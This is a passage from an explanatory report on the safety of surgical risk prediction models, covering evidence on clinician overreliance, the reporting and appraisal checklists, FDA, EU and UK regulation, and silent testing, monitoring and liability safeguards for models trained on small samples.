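None of these studies deliberately showed clinicians wrong predictions, so they can't measure overreliance directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. Surgeons who saw MySurgeryRisk's output predicted no better afterwards, and staff in Singapore often saw little use for CARES-ML, which suggests that clinicians gave both tools little weight. In St Louis, clinicians moved their predictions towards the model's, but their accuracy improved little or not at all. That could mean they followed the model into errors about as often as it helped them avoid them, or that its predictions added little to what they already knew.

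The benefit of a prediction seems to depend more on the care that follows it than on how much clinicians trust it. The favourable Danish results came from a programme in which patients in every risk group received a defined package of care. In Singapore, staff had a score but were unsure how to act on it. Rohatgi and Mathur similarly argue that prediction can be insufficient without a way to help the patients at risk. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the Danish packages might work equally well without the model. If they do, a hospital with little data would be better off spending its money on physiotherapists than on software.

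All of this evidence concerns models developed on large datasets. The Danish model was developed on 18,403 patients, the St Louis models on tens of thousands, and the Singapore programme drew on about 100,000. No trial described here tested a model trained on a few hundred patients. The results are no reassurance for a hospital that wants to use one, because a model that adds little when it is accurate has even less to offer when its predictions are unstable. Periop ORACLE adds a reason for caution, because clinicians' assessments moved towards the displayed predictions and would probably have done so even if a much weaker model had produced them.

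A small specialist unit can't easily answer this question with its own trial. At 42 operations a year, the London epilepsy centre would need more than 28 years to recruit as many patients as AIDPRO-CRC. But within months it could run mock conferences like the Danish ones, using past patients whose outcomes it already knows. These would show whether the model changes the team's decisions before it affects any child's treatment.

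## What safeguards exist, and what do they leave open?

Most prediction models first appear in a journal article, so editors and peer reviewers are the first people outside the team who can stop a weak one. Their two main aids are TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and others, 2024), a 27-item checklist of what authors should report, and PROBAST+AI (2025), a set of questions for judging how well they did the work. Both cover ordinary regression as well as machine learning.

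### What authors should report

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should explain how they arrived at the number of patients used to develop the model and the number used to test it, and why each was enough. They should name their measures of discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness. They should also give the full model, as a formula or code. This item matters most for using a model at other hospitals, because they can't test it on their own patients if the formula is secret.

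A reporting checklist can help readers see that a sample is too small, but it can't make the sample larger, and it only helps if authors comply. The original TRIPOD checklist of 2015 included an item on explaining the sample size, yet seven years later only one of the 36 cancer studies that Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed justified its sample size. Most medical journals now require authors to follow frameworks like TRIPOD, according to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025), but some don't, and many models are older than the frameworks.

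### PROBAST+AI and a model trained on 300 patients

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it measured the model's performance. The two sets are separate because a team can measure a poor model honestly or exaggerate the performance of a good one.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict complications before an operation. It has records of 300 patients, 45 of whom (15%) had a complication. Its team trains a boosting model with 20 predictors on 210 patients and tests it on the other 90. The table applies shortened versions of some of the questions to this example.

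| Question | What the team did | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Development* | | |
| Was the sample size reasonable? | Used 210 patients, when even a regression with 20 parameters would need about 1,640 | No |
| Were the predictors available when clinicians would use the model? | Included blood loss during the operation | No |
| If the team corrected for a rare outcome, did it recalibrate? | Copied patients with complications until they made up half the training data, and left the predictions as they were | No |
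| Did the team try to limit overfitting? | Used shallow trees | Probably yes |
| *Evaluation* | | |
| Did the team test on more than the training patients? | Tested on 90 others | Yes |
| Was the sample size reasonable? | Had about 14 complications in the test set | No |
| Did the team measure performance appropriately? | Reported only the AUROC | No |

Copying the patients with complications multiplies the odds of a complication in the training data by about 5.7, so even a model with no other faults would predict a risk of about 50% for a patient whose true risk is 15%.

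The team could quickly fix several of these problems by dropping blood loss, leaving the training data unbalanced and checking calibration. It could also replace the split with bootstrapping, which is acceptable under PROBAST+AI if the team repeats every modelling step in each new sample. But it would still have only 45 complications with which to develop and test the model.

With 3,000 patients from the same hospital and a careful analysis, a model could get a good answer to every PROBAST+AI question without any external validation. The safeguard is a separate judgement of applicability, in which reviewers consider whether the study's patients match those for whom they would use the model. A surgeon in another city should have serious concerns about applicability. No question directly covers how much one patient's prediction would change with a different sample, or how the patient would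 do without surgery.

Moons and colleagues chose the questions through three rounds of surveys, the last with 131 respondents, and a meeting of experts. This is a sensible way to collect expertise, but it doesn't show that models with good ratings perform better in hospitals. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes only five questions for a faster first look.

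Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) say in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that leading journals should require external validation on large enough independent datasets, and that results without it are best read as an upper limit on performance. Such a rule would probably have kept many overfitted models out of those journals. It would also exclude a unit that performs 42 operations a year unless it joined with others, which may be better anyway.

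### The United States: which tools escape review

Publishing a model doesn't settle whether anyone may use it on patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but a 2016 law excludes some decision support. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January. Software escapes regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

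1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and published studies.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives one specific output fails the third condition. But the FDA says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Two of its examples, both of which would escape review, are close to surgical prediction. One tool estimates the risk of death and complications up to a year after a lung transplant. The other directs patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. The transplant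 tool would be subject to review if it analysed scans or genomic data, or if it used near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action.

By the same reasoning, a monitor that predicts low blood pressure from a continuous tracing is a device, while a calculator that uses age, diagnosis and routine blood results before an operation may not be. An epilepsy model would be a device if it analysed a child's brain scan directly, but might not be if it used the radiologist's written findings.

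The FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The danger is greater when clinicians have little time, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition. For other software, the main remedy is disclosure. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data, method and validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data.

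Disclosure would let a careful surgeon see that a model was built on data from 300 patients at one hospital. But the FDA sets no minimum sample size, and it does not check tools that escape review. In one of the agency's examples, a mammography tool developed with 100,000 cases from ten sites still counts as a device because its developers disclose too little about the data and the reasons for each recommendation. A tool built on 300 patients might escape review if its developers disclosed all its weaknesses.

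It is also doubtful that a surgeon can independently review a predicted risk. *Regulating cancer risk prediction*, a legal analysis of similar rules in Canada, raises the objection that clinicians can't easily replicate how a model combines many related factors. Explanations did little to help clinicians reject biased advice in the *JAMA* trial, so the fourth condition seems a weak protection against overreliance.

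Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's January revision changed. The agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual to make such changes without public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the revision isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. An article in the National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. That criterion is especially hard to apply to a risk estimate, which isn't a treatment option.

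### The European Union: a duty that has not started

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative but sets no minimum number of patients.

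Most AI medical devices count as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the exception is a narrow category of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Industry groups wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but lawmakers rejected that in May 2026, so manufacturers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

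These duties don't apply yet. The technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and lawmakers adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, medical device law remains the main control.

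Even when Article 14 applies, awareness of a tool's mistakes may not be enough alone to prevent overreliance. The Beijing researchers warned clinicians about their knee tool's mistakes, but the clinicians still followed many of those mistakes.

### The United Kingdom: too little regulation or too much?

In *Hidden risks of predictive models in healthcare*, Alderman, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that many predictive models are potentially unsafe and under-regulated. British law requires evidence that a medical device is safe and effective for all the patients it is meant for. But Future Medicine reports that many developers don't realise their software is a medical device, so the rule has little effect on them. Few models have been rigorously tested in real conditions, and developers rarely re-evaluate them later. Alderman and colleagues want the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline to become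 mandatory and developers to be more open about their data.

The opposing concern is that heavier rules would keep useful tools from patients. Alderman shares this concern and warns of barriers "so high that it is impossible to create newer, better models". Many models are free to use, so their developers have little money for evaluation or monitoring. Alderman suggests that this may need to change.

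If a new model is blocked, surgeons will keep using their own estimates or an older score such as POSSUM, which predicted far too many complications in the gynaecological cancer study. Strict rules that apply only to new models could therefore leave patients with worse predictions. The case for stricter rules is much stronger if they also cover the scores already in use.

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission to advise on reform. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and its manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once the model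 had proved safe. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that many manufacturers self-declare their AI software as Class I, the lowest-risk category. The commission thinks some of these tools may need outside oversight before hospitals use them. In its call for evidence, 73% of respondents said the current framework isn't enough to ensure safety and performance, though people who answer such calls tend to have strong views.

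Staged authorisation seems a reasonable answer to both concerns, because patients would get a promising model early and the regulator would limit the damage if it failed. It would work less well for rare operations, where a supervised trial period might include too few patients to show whether the model works. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, is also one of Alderman's co-authors, so the paper and the recommendations are not independent judgements. The recommendations don't themselves change the law, and the government had not responded to them when the commission published them.

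The National Commission recommends that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors (how people actually use a tool) during design and testing, which is directly relevant to overreliance. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

### Testing a model silently

A hospital can test a model before any clinician sees its predictions, whatever the regulator requires. In a silent test, the software stores its predictions for current patients without showing them to staff, who treat the patients as usual. The hospital later compares the predictions with the patients' actual outcomes.

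A hospital can test a model silently by running it on current patients without showing clinicians the predictions. This can expose faults that a test on old records would miss. For example, an old record may include a blood result that arrived on the afternoon of the operation, which a model running in the morning clinic wouldn't have. The predictions also can't affect anyone's care during the test, so they can't become self-fulfilling and mislead the hospital, as they can after launch. If surgeons record their own estimates during the test, the hospital can also see whether the model adds anything to them.

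A silent test mainly helps detect poor transfer, and its precision depends on the number of patients. A hospital with 500 relevant operations a year and a complication rate of 15% would see about 38 complications in six months. Even if the model predicted exactly 38, the true complication rate could be about 26% lower or 34% higher than predicted. The test would reveal a threefold error in the predicted rate, but it couldn't confirm that the model was well calibrated.

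The main evidence for silent testing is failures it would probably have caught, such as SORG's in Gijón, rather than trials showing that it protects patients. Silent testing can't detect overreliance, because clinicians never see the model's output. To detect overreliance, the hospital needs an exercise like the Danish mock conferences, or a trial.

### Monitoring after launch

Because models drift, a hospital has to keep checking them. Cabitza and colleagues call monitoring after launch essential but largely neglected. The MHRA quotes the head of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in British hospitals, as saying that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the drift in heart surgery scores supports it.

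Suppose the complication rate rises to 20% while the model still predicts an average of 15%. The hospital would need about 430 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from the totals alone. That would take about ten months at 500 operations a year but ten years at 42, so small units would have to pool their monitoring data.

A hospital can detect changes in its patients or their records sooner than errors in the predictions, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A sudden rise in missing albumin results or in the average age of patients gives staff a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

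Extra care for high-risk patients can prevent the complications a model predicted and make an accurate model look wrong, so the hospital needs to record what care each patient received. If it isn't yet clear that showing clinicians the predictions helps patients, the hospital could also keep hiding them for a small random group of patients for comparison.

These safeguards need staff to carry them out. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which provided research for the British commission, says the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale it now needs.

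### Refusing to predict for unfamiliar patients

A hospital can also set the software to give no prediction for a patient unlike those in the development data. This addresses both small samples and poor transfer to other hospitals. The easiest method is to check that each of the patient's values falls within the range in the development data, but this misses unusual combinations. If 10% of 300 patients were over 80 and 10% had severe kidney disease, and the two were unrelated, about three patients would have had both. An 83-year-old woman with severe kidney disease would pass the checks on age and kidney function, although the model had almost no data on people like her.

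The effective sample size described earlier can flag unfamiliar patients if developers supply their bootstrap models, but Cabitza and colleagues still list detecting these patients reliably as an unsolved problem. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians missed more needed treatments when the software withheld scores, so hospitals that withhold predictions should require clinicians to record their own risk assessment.

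### Who may act, and who is liable?

A hospital can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by deciding in advance who may act on it and how. For example, an anaesthetist might be allowed to book an intensive care bed because of a high predicted risk, while nobody may cancel an operation or downgrade a patient's care because of a prediction alone. Such a rule doesn't make clinicians better at spotting wrong predictions, but it does give them clear instructions, which staff in Singapore lacked. Staff in the Danish programme had clear instructions, although the results can't show how much the instructions helped.

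Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales. A patient therefore can't sue the model and has to bring any claim against a person or an organisation, such as the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer. How a court would divide the blame among them is much less certain, and the taskforce has been preparing a legal statement on liability for harm from AI.

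The British commission wants contracts to set out what manufacturers and hospitals must each do to control risks. HTN reports that the aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff with all the responsibility once a tool is in use. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. But these contracts can't help a hospital that trains a model on its own 300 patients, because it has no outside manufacturer to share the responsibility with.
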